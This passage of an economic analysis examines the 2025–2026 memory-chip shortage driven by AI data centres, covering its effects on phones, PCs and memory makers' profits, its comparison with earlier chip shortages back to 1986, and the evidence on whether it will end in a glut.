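"Twenty years" may also be an overestimate. Memory prices have fallen by about 15% a year since 2010, according to AI Impacts, and at that rate a sixfold rise cancels about eleven years of decline. Lemire may have used a higher current price than the German shops charge. Either way, no earlier boom in the records since 1957 cancelled anything like a decade of falling prices.

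### Who got the memory

Memory makers supplied cloud companies first. In November 2025 they were already giving priority to server customers and supplying PC makers with no more than before, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025). Some PC makers then tried to buy finished modules from smaller companies. In the spring of 2026, most of the additional DRAM went into large modules for AI servers. North American cloud companies signed long-term agreements and then ordered more, and these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

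The cloud companies also set the price for everyone else, because when they accepted higher prices, other customers had to match them or lose their allocation. Phone makers could not keep doing so for long because memory is a large part of what a phone costs. The cloud companies could keep paying, though they also had to spend heavily. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory made up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

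That gives a rough idea of how much a few companies spent on memory. CSIS put the planned spending of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet at about $650 billion, and 47% of that is about $305 billion. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports TrendForce's latest forecasts for 2027 and their growth rates, which imply that the world spent about $1 trillion on DRAM and flash in 2026. The four companies would then account for about 30% of that spending. This share could be well off, because TrendForce's group of cloud companies may be larger than CSIS's four. But it fits the estimates that all data centres together take between 50% and 70%, since many other companies also own data centres.

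Makers of televisions and set-top boxes had low priority for supply. The big memory makers were leaving the market for the DRAM used in these products, and the Taiwanese companies could not expand fast enough to replace them. Suppliers also moved some capacity away from graphics memory, so its price rose despite disappointing demand.

PC makers were somewhat better protected, because memory makers kept delivering the volumes they had promised for 2026. PC makers had trouble getting more than that. Many buyers saved money by switching to lower-capacity modules, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026).

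Small companies without contracts paid the most. In February 2026 a 64-gigabyte server module cost $820–950 on contract and $2,200–2,500 on the spot market, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). At the midpoints, a small firm buying on the spot market paid about 2.7 times as much per module as a large customer with a contract.

Supply outside long-term contracts may have tightened further in the autumn. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, published in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, Han (2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. That forecast cannot apply to the whole industry, since TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. It more plausibly describes the supply left for module makers and distributors who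 buy without long-term agreements.

On a podcast, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "quite terrible" that personal computers take up such a large share of scarce DRAM, TechRadar reports. After a backlash, he said the remark had been taken out of context. Giving servers more of the DRAM would benefit OpenAI, but it could also be more efficient, because a personal computer uses its memory for a few hours a day and a busy server uses it almost all the time.

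American industry groups wanted the US government to steer memory towards consumer products, but doing so would have been harder by the end of the year. Long-term agreements with price ceilings by then covered nearly half of the DRAM that customers were buying, so an order to help phone makers could have forced suppliers to break contracts with other customers.

### Phones and PCs

The market research firm IDC repeatedly cut its forecast for 2026 phone shipments. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a survey of the shortage, collects IDC's figures. The AI model Claude wrote the survey, so it is weaker evidence than IDC's own releases, though TechRadar also reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%.

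| Date of IDC's forecast | Expected change in phone shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% |

The largest revision came in February, during the quarter when contract prices nearly doubled. In the third quarter, IDC counted 22% fewer phones and 20.1% fewer PCs than a year earlier. Part of the fall in PCs would probably have happened anyway, because many people had replaced their computers in 2025 before Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Phones had no such deadline, so their decline is better evidence of the shortage's effect.

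The shortage affected cheap phones most. In February, IDC's Nabila Popal said that phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, would become "permanently uneconomical", even after memory prices stabilised. Those devices make up roughly one in seven phones sold in a normal year.

A cheap phone has less memory than an expensive one, but more relative to its price. In an example with invented figures, a $120 phone has 4 gigabytes of DRAM and 64 gigabytes of flash, while a $1,000 phone has 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of flash. In this example, the price of DRAM then rises from $3 to $12 a gigabyte, and the price of flash from about 6 cents to 25 cents.

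| | $120 phone, before | $120 phone, after | $1,000 phone, before | $1,000 phone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $12 | $48 | $36 | $144 |
| Flash | $4 | $16 | $16 | $64 |
| Other parts and assembly | $64 | $64 | $400 | $400 |
| Total cost | $80 | $128 | $452 | $608 |

The cheap phone now costs $8 more to make than it sells for. To keep a $40 margin over production cost, its maker would have to raise the price by 40%, to $168. The maker of the expensive phone would need to raise its price by only 16%, or could absorb the whole $156 cost increase and still have $392 left for marketing, shops and profit.

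Cutting memory helps the cheap phone less. Going from 4 gigabytes of DRAM to 3 saves $12, a quarter of the extra cost, and the phone may not run current apps well. Cutting the expensive phone from 12 gigabytes to 8 saves $48, and many buyers would hardly notice.

According to Counterpoint figures in Hetzscholdt's survey, phone prices rose by 15% worldwide in 2026 and by 21% in India, the most of any market. If these are averages over all phones sold, they partly reflect the disappearance of cheap models, which raises the average even when no individual phone costs more. That would make them a poor measure of how the shortage affected someone who had expected to spend $100.

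It is hard to separate phone sales lost to high prices from those lost because phone makers couldn't get chips. By the third quarter, price was probably the larger problem. DRAMeXchange found that flash storage for phones had become relatively plentiful because phone makers were ordering less and did not want to pay more. But low-power DRAM was still scarce because suppliers were using their capacity for AI products, so a phone maker with unexpectedly strong sales might have had trouble getting enough of it.

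### Laptops, consoles and cars

HP, Dell and Apple raised laptop prices, and Sony and Nintendo raised the prices of the PlayStation 5 and Switch 2. Valve's Steam Machine, a small gaming computer, went on sale at $1,049. Consoles are particularly vulnerable to rising memory prices because their makers normally sell the same design for many years, expecting its parts to get cheaper, and can't reduce the memory without breaking games that need it.

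Laptop prices rose some time after memory prices. PC makers stocked up on parts early in 2026, so some laptops sold in the spring contained memory bought for far less than it then cost. In July, DRAMeXchange expected retail prices to rise across the board as parts bought at higher prices reached finished machines. PC makers had also bought so many solid-state drives in the first half of the year that they resisted further price increases in the second, and suppliers became more flexible.

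Car production seems to have held up better. In July, DRAMeXchange listed cars and networking equipment among the products whose demand for older DRAM was still fairly healthy. A car sells for so much that its maker can afford a large increase in the price of its memory, provided it can get the chips. Carmakers could also afford to pay more for 50-cent microcontrollers in 2021, but they still closed factories, so healthy demand for DRAM doesn't prove that every carmaker had enough.

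### Why spot prices levelled off first

For several months after spot prices stopped rising steadily, contract prices kept rising, though more slowly. In late May, TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* described the spot market as stagnant while sellers were still pushing contract prices up. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update* reported that buyers refused to accept higher quotes in a period when the price of common DDR4 chips rose by just 0.28%. The lull did not extend to DDR5 modules, whose spot prices were at record highs in July, according to Han's *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (2026).

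By late November, spot prices for the two common types of PC memory chip were falling slightly, with DDR4 down 0.95% and DDR5 down 0.71% in the latest figures. Both were still well above the contract prices TechRadar reported.

| Chip | Contract price | Spot price, 27 November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-gigabit DDR4 | $27.50 (October) | $42.71 | 55% |
| 16-gigabit DDR5 | $48 (September) | $60.33 | 26% |

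The two prices moved differently because different customers pay them. Module makers, distributors and small electronics firms make up much of the spot market. They sell mainly to consumers, so they stop bidding when consumers stop buying. The cloud companies, whose demand was still growing, buy mostly on contract.

A wide gap between contract and spot prices also lets suppliers keep raising contract prices while the spot price is flat or falling slightly, until the two are close. A PC maker that pays $27.50 under contract would have to pay $42.71 on the spot market, so its supplier can ask for more next quarter. For DDR5, the two prices may already have been close by late November. If the contract price rose by TrendForce's 10–15% in the fourth quarter, it was between $53 and $55, and the gap had shrunk to roughly 9–14%.

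Long-term agreements slow the rise in average prices. If half of all purchases were under a price ceiling that suppliers had already reached, and the average contract price rose by 12.5%, the price of the other half would have risen by about 25%. This is only an illustration, since some of the ceilings probably left room for an increase, but a customer without an agreement could easily have faced a larger rise than the average.

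The market for flash weakened more clearly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that in early October TrendForce expected flash contract prices to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter. By the end of November TrendForce had cut its forecast to 8–13%. Chinese cloud companies had reduced their orders for solid-state drives because they could not get enough AI processors, already had large stocks and were slow to earn money from AI. These cuts exceeded the extra orders from North America. Some of the Chinese companies also ordered less server DRAM, but North American companies bought what they gave up.

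In October the contract price of one common flash chip stayed the same after rising for 21 months. This is better evidence of weaker demand than the small fall in DRAM spot prices, because large customers buy on contract.

### Record profits and a loss at Samsung

Memory makers earned more than ever. The table shows results for the third quarter of 2026, or June to August for Micron. The figures for the three largest makers come from Hetzscholdt's survey, and TechRadar confirms Samsung's total. The results for CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, come from 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

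| Company | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) | – |
| SK Hynix | operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion | 80% (operating) |
| Micron | revenue of $54.2 billion | 87% (gross) |
| CXMT | revenue of 118.7 billion yuan | 89.5% (gross) |

Samsung said it was the first technology company to earn an operating profit of more than 100 trillion won in a quarter. Its chip division made 106.5 trillion won, about 99% of the total. That was about seven times the 14.9 trillion won the division lost in all of 2023. Micron's revenue in three months was three and a half times its revenue in its entire 2023 financial year.

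CXMT's gross margin was slightly higher than Micron's, even though CXMT competes mainly in ordinary DRAM and is well behind the Korean companies in HBM. This is further evidence that by 2026 a company could make an enormous profit without selling HBM. CXMT's revenue was about seven times what it had been a year earlier, and its share of the world market rose from 5% to 9%.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, down from more than 90% about a year earlier. CXMT and the Taiwanese companies were growing faster because the big three had left them the customers who wanted older or cheaper memory. Their revenue grew faster than the amount of memory they supplied because the prices of those products rose so much.

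The shortage hurt Samsung's phone business, which is one of the world's largest. The company's device division, which makes phones and televisions, had an operating loss of 0.8 trillion won, less than 1% of what the chip division earned. TechRadar reports that the mobile and network business within the device division lost money. Some of the phone business's costs were probably income for the chip business, because Samsung's phones contain a lot of Samsung memory. Phone makers that own no memory factories don't have this offset.

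## How the shortages differ

Comparisons of the two shortages usually attribute the 2026 one to AI demand and the pandemic one to broken supply chains. Alex He, in *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, blames the pandemic shortage largely on "logistics and temporary disruptions" and the new one on a lasting change in what memory factories make. IndustryWeek's *Another Chip Shortage Is on the Horizon* (2026) more accurately attributes the pandemic shortage to lockdowns combined with rising demand. Such comparisons tend to conflate whether a shortage came from more demand or less supply with whether it affected one kind of chip or many.

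### Cause and breadth

The shortages of 1993–1995 and 2025–2026 were caused mainly by strong demand and began in memory. The 2016–2018 shortage was confined to memory, but its cause is less clear because supply growth slowed just as demand increased. The pandemic shortage affected many kinds of chip, and demand was its main cause overall, although lost production hurt carmakers badly in 2021.

The shortage of 1986–1989 was also narrow, but many buyers blamed it on supply. *High Price DRAMs* (1989) reports a rumour that Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had ordered makers to halt DRAM shipments after the US–Japan agreement, to "empty the pipeline". MITI denied using such tactics, but some US Commerce Department officials believed it had.

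None of the five shortages was both broad and mainly caused by lost supply, although many people remember the pandemic shortage that way. A shortage's breadth is therefore poor evidence of its cause. Breadth depends mostly on which factories are full. A DRAM fab makes little except memory, so demand for memory can surge without affecting the supply of microcontrollers. The older fabs that filled up in 2020 made chips for cars, routers and consoles, so the buyers of all those chips ran short at the same time.

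A memory shortage can still affect many industries, because nearly everything electronic contains some memory. In June 2026 an industry coalition warned the US government that prices could rise for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications (Uko 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*).

### What prices and quantities show

When price and quantity both rise, demand must have risen. Whether supply also fell short depends on how fast shipments would normally have grown, and that is often the hardest number to find.

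Growth in demand is easiest to identify in the 1990s. DRAM revenue rose by 78% in 1994, according to I-Connect007. IC Insights' *A New Era for DRAM Bit Volume Growth* (2014) puts growth in bits at more than 70% a year from 1994 to 2000. These figures imply that the price per bit rose by less than 5% in 1994, while Dataquest's lower revenue figures imply that it fell by at least 6%. Either way, customers bought more than 70% more memory in a year without the usual price cut of about a third, so demand must have been growing very fast.

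The result for 2017 depends on how much growth in shipments counts as normal. The price per bit rose 47% and shipments grew 20%. With the illustrative elasticities used earlier, 0.1 for supply and 0.3 for demand, a 47% price rise would lead makers to supply about 4% more and buyers to buy about 11% less. Demand then accounts for three quarters of the pressure on prices if normal growth was 20%, but only about a quarter if it was 30%, because shipments would have been nearly 8% too low. The 30% baseline seems better, since shipments had grown by 28% in 2012, 26% in 2013 and 40% in 2016. Supply also got worse during the boom. IC Insights found that shipments from May 2017 to January 2018 averaged only 13% more than a year earlier.

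During the pandemic shortage, the total number of chips sold rose by about a fifth in 2021 at slightly higher prices, which suggests that demand rose. This test is much less useful for car chips, because customers mostly waited longer instead of paying much more, and there is no good count of how many microcontrollers carmakers received.

The data for 1986–1989 are too poor to show whether the shortage came from higher demand or lower output. Estimates from 1988 suggest that makers were shipping more bits, so demand had probably risen. But MITI, Japan's trade ministry, was pressing for production cuts in 1987, and there are no reliable totals for that year to show how far output fell below its normal path. Irwin reports that Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, but this is weak evidence about world supply because Micron was a small American company that the Japanese controls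 did not cover.

Demand is again the main cause in 2026, though shipments grew far less than prices. Samsung's DRAM revenue rose 43% in the last quarter of 2025 and its average price about 40%, according to figures in I-Connect007, so it shipped only about 2% more. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the average price rose about fourfold and shipments perhaps 10–20%. If the demand elasticity stayed at 0.3, the price rise alone would have cut purchases by about a third. Demand would have had to grow by roughly 65–80%, including anything buyers ordered out of fear, for shipments to rise as much as they did.

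Anyone watching only the average selling price of DRAM, including HBM, could easily have missed the start of the shortage. Hutcheson points out that increases in this average peaked in 2024 and then steadily shrank, while the spot price per bit began to soar in May 2025.

IDC (2026) names AI as the main cause of the 2026 shortage but also cites "deliberate supply discipline" by the big memory makers. Growth in shipments does not rule this out, because the makers might have produced more than before and still chosen to build less than they could.

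The table compares the five shortages. Its figures for makers, prices and quantities refer to DRAM, except in the pandemic column.

| | 1986–1989 | 1993–1995 | 2016–2018 | 2020–2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Disputed: recovering demand, output limits, poor yields | PC demand, with a late new chip | Server and phone demand, with slow supply growth | Demand for electronics, too few older fabs, accidents and lockdowns | AI data centres, after low investment in 2023 |
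| Chips affected | DRAM and some static RAM | DRAM | DRAM and flash | Microcontrollers, analog chips and many others | Nearly all memory, then some other parts |
| Makers | Mostly Japanese firms, with 80–90% of sales | About 20 | Three, with about 96% of sales | Many, but few for some car chips | Three, with about 90% of sales |
| Price rise | 60% on contract and fourfold in shops, in a year | Almost none, but three or four times the trend by 1995 | About 90% | About 3% per chip in 2021 | About fourfold in a year |
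| Quantity shipped | Probably up in 1988, with no reliable total | Bits up over 70% in 1994 | Bits up 20% in 2017, after 40% in 2016 | Chips up about 21% in 2021 | Bits up perhaps 10–20% in a year |
| Duration | About two years | Just over three years | About two years | Nearly three years | Since mid-2025 and continuing |
| Who went without | Computer makers outside Japan, especially small ones | Small PC makers | Few buyers, though most paid more | Carmakers and makers of medical devices and consoles | Makers of cheap phones, PCs and small electronics |
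| What ended it | Better yields and new capacity | Converted production lines and new fabs | New capacity and smaller orders from cloud companies | Weaker demand for electronics, and reopened plants | – |

The price rises are hard to compare because buyers paid different prices. In John McCallum's retail series, the price of a megabyte rose from $199 to $505 in July 1988, and Tedium (2016) writes that prices stayed high for nearly a year. The July increase was a bigger monthly jump than the 75% rise for one type of DRAM in early 2026. But the series records the cheapest memory on sale, so one shop selling out could raise the recorded price sharply, and contract buyers in 1988 paid far less than $505.

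### A missing part and an expensive one

The pandemic shortage had the smallest average price rise of the modern cases but stopped the most factories. A car needs all its chips, so one missing microcontroller can delay its production.

A shortage of many different parts can halt production much more often than a shortage of one. Suppose a product needs 50 different scarce parts, and its maker has enough of each one in 99% of weeks. If the shortages are unrelated, the maker has all 50 in only about 60% of weeks, compared with 99% if only one part were scarce. Real shortages tend to coincide, which would raise the 60% somewhat, but a carmaker in 2021 still had many more parts that could halt production than a phone maker that is short only of memory.

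A phone maker can also fit less memory, because a phone with 8 gigabytes instead of 12 still works, while a car needs all of its brake controllers. Or it can charge more and sell fewer phones. Fortune (2026) reported in May that entry-level 5G phones in India cost about 30% more than in October. In 2021, most of the damage was cars that factories could not finish, while in 2026 more of it is lost sales of phones and PCs that people decide not to buy.

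Memory shortages can also delay whole products. A games console needs a fixed amount of memory, and Valve delayed its Steam Machine because of "memory and storage shortages", according to IndustryWeek. Hewlett-Packard postponed a computer for the same reason in 1988. Even server makers may have to leave machines unfinished, because a server needs both memory and processors, and both were short. Inventec, a large maker of server circuit boards, warned in July 2026 that widening gaps in supply could reduce its shipments (Lee, 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*).

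### Restarting a plant or building one

Lost production can come back fairly quickly because the factories, machines and trained workers still exist. Renesas returned to its previous output 97 days after its fire. Malaysian packaging plants could start working through their backlog once lockdowns eased. Similarly, if blocked ports caused a shortage, clearing them would let supply recover.

In 2026, memory makers have no closed plants to reopen. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that building a memory fab and scaling up production takes three to five years. It expects the three largest makers to invest more than four times as much in 2027 as in 2024, with little effect on supply or prices in the next year or two. Until the new fabs are ready, the shortage can end only if demand falls.

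Reopening plants helped carmakers during the pandemic shortage but did not end it, because there were still too few older fabs. The shortage eased for many carmakers only after phone and PC companies cut their orders. People who remember 2021 as a shipping crisis may therefore be too hopeful that the 2026 shortage will clear up in a few months.

The 1986–1989 shortage had a partial remedy that the 2026 shortage lacks. To the extent that MITI's guidance was holding back output, the ministry could relax it, as it did from 1989. The remedy was partial because low yields of the 1-megabit chip also limited output, and no government could have raised them as easily.

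Advice to buyers should also depend on the cause. IndustryWeek suggests finding additional suppliers, holding more stock and considering other designs, though it acknowledges that these won't always be feasible. A second supplier helps much less when every supplier is full than when a fire shuts down the first. Qualifying one also costs money, and a source told Flamm that just testing a second supplier's version of a chip already in use cost about $120,000 in the 1980s. Holding more stock helps in either kind of shortage if a company builds it up beforehand, but it makes the shortage worse if everyone starts once memory is scarce.

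Redesigning products is more promising in 2026 than it was in 2021, because products can be designed to use less of the scarce part, memory. Redesign was harder for carmakers in 2021, who had to test each replacement chip for safety.

### Losing a place and being outbid

Carmakers in 2021 could afford the chips they were missing, but they had lost their place in the queue. Long-term contracts also kept chips from simply going to the buyers who would pay the most.

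In 2026, who gets memory depends much more on price. Alex He writes that cloud companies order in huge volumes, care less about price than makers of consumer electronics, and are supplied first. Fortune reports that Nvidia is also now competing with Apple, Samsung and every maker of Android phones for low-power DRAM, the memory used in phones, which it plans to put in processors for running AI models.

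Memory is a large cost for both AI companies and phone makers, which suggests that AI companies don't tolerate high prices simply because memory is a small part of what they buy. Deloitte estimates that memory makes up about a quarter of the parts cost of a high-end rack of AI servers, while Alex He gives 15–20% for a smartphone, though the two estimates may come from different stages of the price rise. At those shares, doubling the price of memory would add about 25% to the cost of the rack's parts and 15–20% to the phone's. AI companies can outbid phone makers because they expect to earn more from each gigabyte, or because their investors are willing to wait for returns.

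Buyers who can pay the higher prices still may not get the memory they need. A Japanese electronics distributor stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones (Sherri Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*). The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, warned that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods" (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Lee cites a supply-chain source who said some companies were reluctant even to talk about shortages, for fear suppliers would redirect their parts to other customers.

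Purchasing managers told Flamm that in an extreme shortage in the 1980s, getting enough chips could matter more than the price. They signed contracts mainly to secure a quantity. TechInsights, however, presents the current shift of concern from price to availability as a change from earlier cycles.

The premium paid by buyers without contracts is a rough measure of how much each shortage hurt weaker buyers. In the autumn of 1988, a 256-kilobit chip cost about 3.7 times as much on the grey market as directly from a maker, using the midpoint of each price range. In March 1995, standard 4-megabit chips were selling for up to 60% above current contract prices, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (1995). In February 2026, a server module cost about 2.7 times as much on the spot market as under contract. These are different products at different stages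 of a shortage, but the 1990s were evidently milder for small buyers than either 1988 or early 2026.

Owning a memory factory has not protected phone makers either. NAND Research's *Call Notes* (2025) reports that Samsung was giving HBM priority over memory for phones. A carmaker in 2021 could learn to keep its orders in place during a slump, but a maker of cheap phones in 2026 may be unable to match what a data centre will pay, even after years as a loyal customer.

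The shortages also benefit different companies. In 2026 memory makers are gaining from higher prices, as they did in 1988, when Japanese makers reportedly earned $1.2 billion from 1-megabit chips, according to Irwin. In 2021 chip prices rose so little that carmakers kept some of the gains by charging more for the cars they could finish.

### The spread beyond memory

The 2026 shortage began in memory but has become less narrow. By the spring it had spread well past HBM to ordinary DRAM, flash and some older kinds of memory, according to Creative Strategies' *The Next Debate in Memory Is Duration, Not Demand*. It then reached hard drives, and Hetzscholdt's survey reports that Seagate has allocated most of its supply of large data-centre drives through 2028. The scarcity of flash probably pushed some buyers towards hard drives, which can replace solid-state drives for data that a company seldom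 needs.

Advanced packaging, which joins AI processors to their HBM, is another constraint. Deloitte lists it among the products in demand because of AI, along with the most advanced logic chips, the small boards on which chips sit, and equipment for making and testing chips. Fusion Worldwide, a parts distributor that benefits when customers worry about supply, argues that past shortages often centred on one product, whereas a finished AI system needs several scarce ones at once. The engineering point is sound, because extra HBM is of little use to a company that cannot get it packaged with a processor.

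By June, prices were rising for much simpler parts. *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) cites an analyst who said AI servers use three to ten times as many capacitors as traditional servers. Capacitors smooth the flow of electricity, and every circuit board has them. Murata, the largest maker of one common type, planned to charge 10–40% more from July for capacitors used in AI servers and high-end car electronics. Makers of power chips, including Infineon and Texas Instruments, had also raised prices. The wait for circuit boards was more than 20 weeks, according to a headline alongside *AI supply chain shortages shift from chips to equipment* (Flora Wang, 2026).

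Higher prices don't prove that these parts are scarce, because some of the suppliers were also paying more for aluminium foil, chemicals and electricity. An increase of 10–40% is also small compared with a fourfold one, so the shortage outside memory seems widespread but fairly mild.

In the pandemic shortage of 2021, the scarce chips were those that cars, laptops and appliances had in common, whereas the 2026 shortages affect the parts used in AI servers. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Bajarin that AI chips took less than 0.2% of the wafers chip makers started in 2024 but brought in roughly 20% of chip revenue. AI processors therefore take very little factory space from ordinary microcontrollers, at least directly.

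Power chips are the most worrying overlap with the pandemic shortage, because cars need them and they were among the parts that ran short in 2021. If data centres began taking them from carmakers, the 2026 shortage could stop car factories as the last one did. Higher prices are an early sign of pressure, but there is little evidence so far of closures on that scale.

### Double ordering and other likenesses

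Buyers over-ordered in both recent shortages. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 26* (2026) found that panic buying was widening the gap between supply and demand and squeezing smaller firms. Alex He mentions reports of street traders and large manufacturers hoarding from Shenzhen to Tokyo to California. NAND Research said the hyperscalers were stockpiling for several years of construction.

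The parts distributor Rand Technology accepts that customers placed many artificial orders in 2021 and 2022 but argues that demand is real this time. In *Straight Answers*, the company's Andrea Klein adds that American hyperscalers receive only 50–70% of the memory they need and hold as little as six weeks' stock. She says they have not cut any orders, even though prices have more than tripled.

A company with a real data centre to fill can still order too much memory for it. If it asks for 50% more than it needs and receives two-thirds of its order, it has exactly what it needs, but its supplier still sees a customer going short. Six weeks' stock isn't obviously low, either. In January 2019, when memory was entering a glut, TrendForce thought five to six weeks was about double the hyperscalers' normal level. They may need larger reserves now that deliveries are less certain, but the figure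 alone doesn't show that they aren't hoarding. By the autumn of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies had cut their memory orders.

Micron's statement that it can meet only half to two-thirds of demand from key customers needs the same caution. Taken at face value, it means those customers want 1.5 to 2 times what they get. GF Securities put the gap for the whole DRAM market at only 4% in early 2026. The two estimates cover different customers and probably different periods, but inflated orders could explain some of the difference. Some buyers have now signed long contracts with prepayments, which make unnecessary orders expensive. This is the best reason to think false orders are less common now.

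Reallocation is also a similarity between the 2026 and pandemic shortages, though people often present it as a difference. In both, most factories kept running, and one group of customers displaced another. Alex He says memory production is increasingly "a zero-sum game", which is true while the fabs are full. It was also true of the older fabs in 2021, when chips for laptops and consoles took capacity that carmakers wanted back.

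Some analysts stress the similarity with earlier memory cycles. Hutcheson sees the shortage partly as a classic reversal after the 2023 glut, and Patel and colleagues place the AI boom in a long series of booms and busts. TechInsights, IndustryWeek and Alex He put more weight on what has changed. Much of their case is that AI has permanently altered the demand for memory. This may well be right, but demand also changed permanently in the 1990s. PC buyers never went back to machines with 1 megabyte of memory, and prices still crashed once supply caught up.

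A better argument for a lasting difference is that supply can now respond only slowly. Howard, who follows memory markets at TechInsights, asks whether the shortage is a familiar temporary imbalance or whether scarcity could become normal, and points out that ordering tools, converting lines and building fabs all take years. In 1995, memory makers could double or triple the number of bits their existing equipment produced by switching to a newer chip, but they have no comparable reserve capacity in 2026.

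## Evidence on whether the AI boom will end in a glut

Fabs take years to build, so those that memory makers order during a shortage open only later, when demand may have changed. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed the chip industry since the 1980s, expects the AI boom to end as earlier memory booms did. "Same cycle, except bigger amplitude," he says in Roytburg's Fortune article *Wall Street thinks memory is AI’s golden ticket* (2026).

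### The case for another crash

According to Shih, memory companies have spent sixty years adding capacity when prices were high, and prices have crashed when the new capacity came online at once. About three years ago, when the industry was losing money, a memory executive told Shih that the company was waiting for the right part of the cycle to start a new fab. Shih now thinks that was the time to build. A fab started then could have been producing during the 2026 shortage. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for CSIS, Howell (2026) also names future overcapacity as a risk, alongside present shortages.

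Memory makers have started to spend. In December 2025 Micron planned to invest about $20 billion that financial year. It now plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of the next financial year and more in the second half, with most of the increase going on buildings, according to *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Micron's September call with investors. In June the South Korean president announced a $576 billion investment drive led by SK Hynix and Samsung, according to The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market*.

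High prices can lead to more building almost automatically. TrendForce cites a report that SK Hynix keeps its investment at around 35% of sales, averaged over three years. If its quarterly sales stayed at 104.6 trillion won, their level in the third quarter of 2026, that rule would eventually allow about 146 trillion won of investment a year. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won in 2026. SK Hynix may well abandon the rule before its investment reaches that level, but a company that follows a similar rule will invest most heavily just after prices have been highest.

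Prices also have further to fall than they did in 1996. Micron's gross margin on memory was 65% in 1995, so its average price could have dropped by 65% before it stopped covering manufacturing costs. With a margin of 87%, it could drop by 87%. The price need not fall that far, but an efficient maker would have a reason to keep producing through most of such a drop.

Some investors seem to agree with Shih. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory shares had stalled over fears of oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, despite its record profits. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that delays in building data centres and doubts about returns would slow AI spending.

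### When the new fabs open

The table lists the main additions to capacity. The SK Hynix dates come from Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) and 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026). The dates for Idaho and P5 come from Hetzscholdt's AI-written survey, so they are less certain.

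| Plant | Company | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | SK Hynix | Full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly for HBM4 |
| ID1, Idaho | Micron | New capacity from mid-2027 |
| Yongin, South Korea, first phase | SK Hynix | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | Around 2028 |
| West Lafayette, Indiana | SK Hynix | Cleanroom in the second half of 2028, volume production of HBM4E in the third quarter of 2029 |
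| M17, Cheongju | SK Hynix | Building work brought forward, cleanrooms to open in stages |
| New Chinese fabs | CXMT | – |

The Indiana plant will package HBM, so it will not add DRAM wafers. The other plants will take some time to affect the market after they open. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that new DRAM capacity will start contributing meaningfully to supply in the second half of 2027 and substantially in 2028.

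The Idaho, Yongin and P5 fabs could therefore all be increasing output within about 18 months of each other, much as new fabs did in the 1990s. But companies can finish a building without filling it with machines. SK Hynix says it will put up the shells early, open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. Micron similarly stopped work on its Utah factory in 1996.

That decision did little for prices in 1996, because other makers were still expanding. Holding back should work better with three large makers, but they need to decide early. The Indiana plant will reach volume production about a year after its cleanroom opens. If a DRAM fab takes as long, a maker installing machines in 2027 is relying on demand in 2028.

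Some extra supply is arriving sooner. SK Hynix expected to ship around 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026). Although this is one company's forecast for one quarter, and shipments can include chips from stock, the increase is large for an industry said to be unable to produce more.

CXMT may be the maker least willing to limit its output. Its share of world DRAM revenue nearly doubled in a year, to about 9%. In December 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that CXMT's capacity would grow more slowly until it finished new fabs, but that better processes would keep its output growing much faster than the industry average. American technology restrictions limit how far it can improve those processes.

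A small maker gains more from expanding than a large one does. With the elasticities used earlier, increasing output by 10% raises revenue by more than 7% for a maker with 9% of the market, but by less than 1% for a maker with a third of the market. In the late 1980s the Korean companies were in a position similar to CXMT's, and their expansion helped end a shortage that had made Japanese makers rich.

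### Whether the memory cycle has changed

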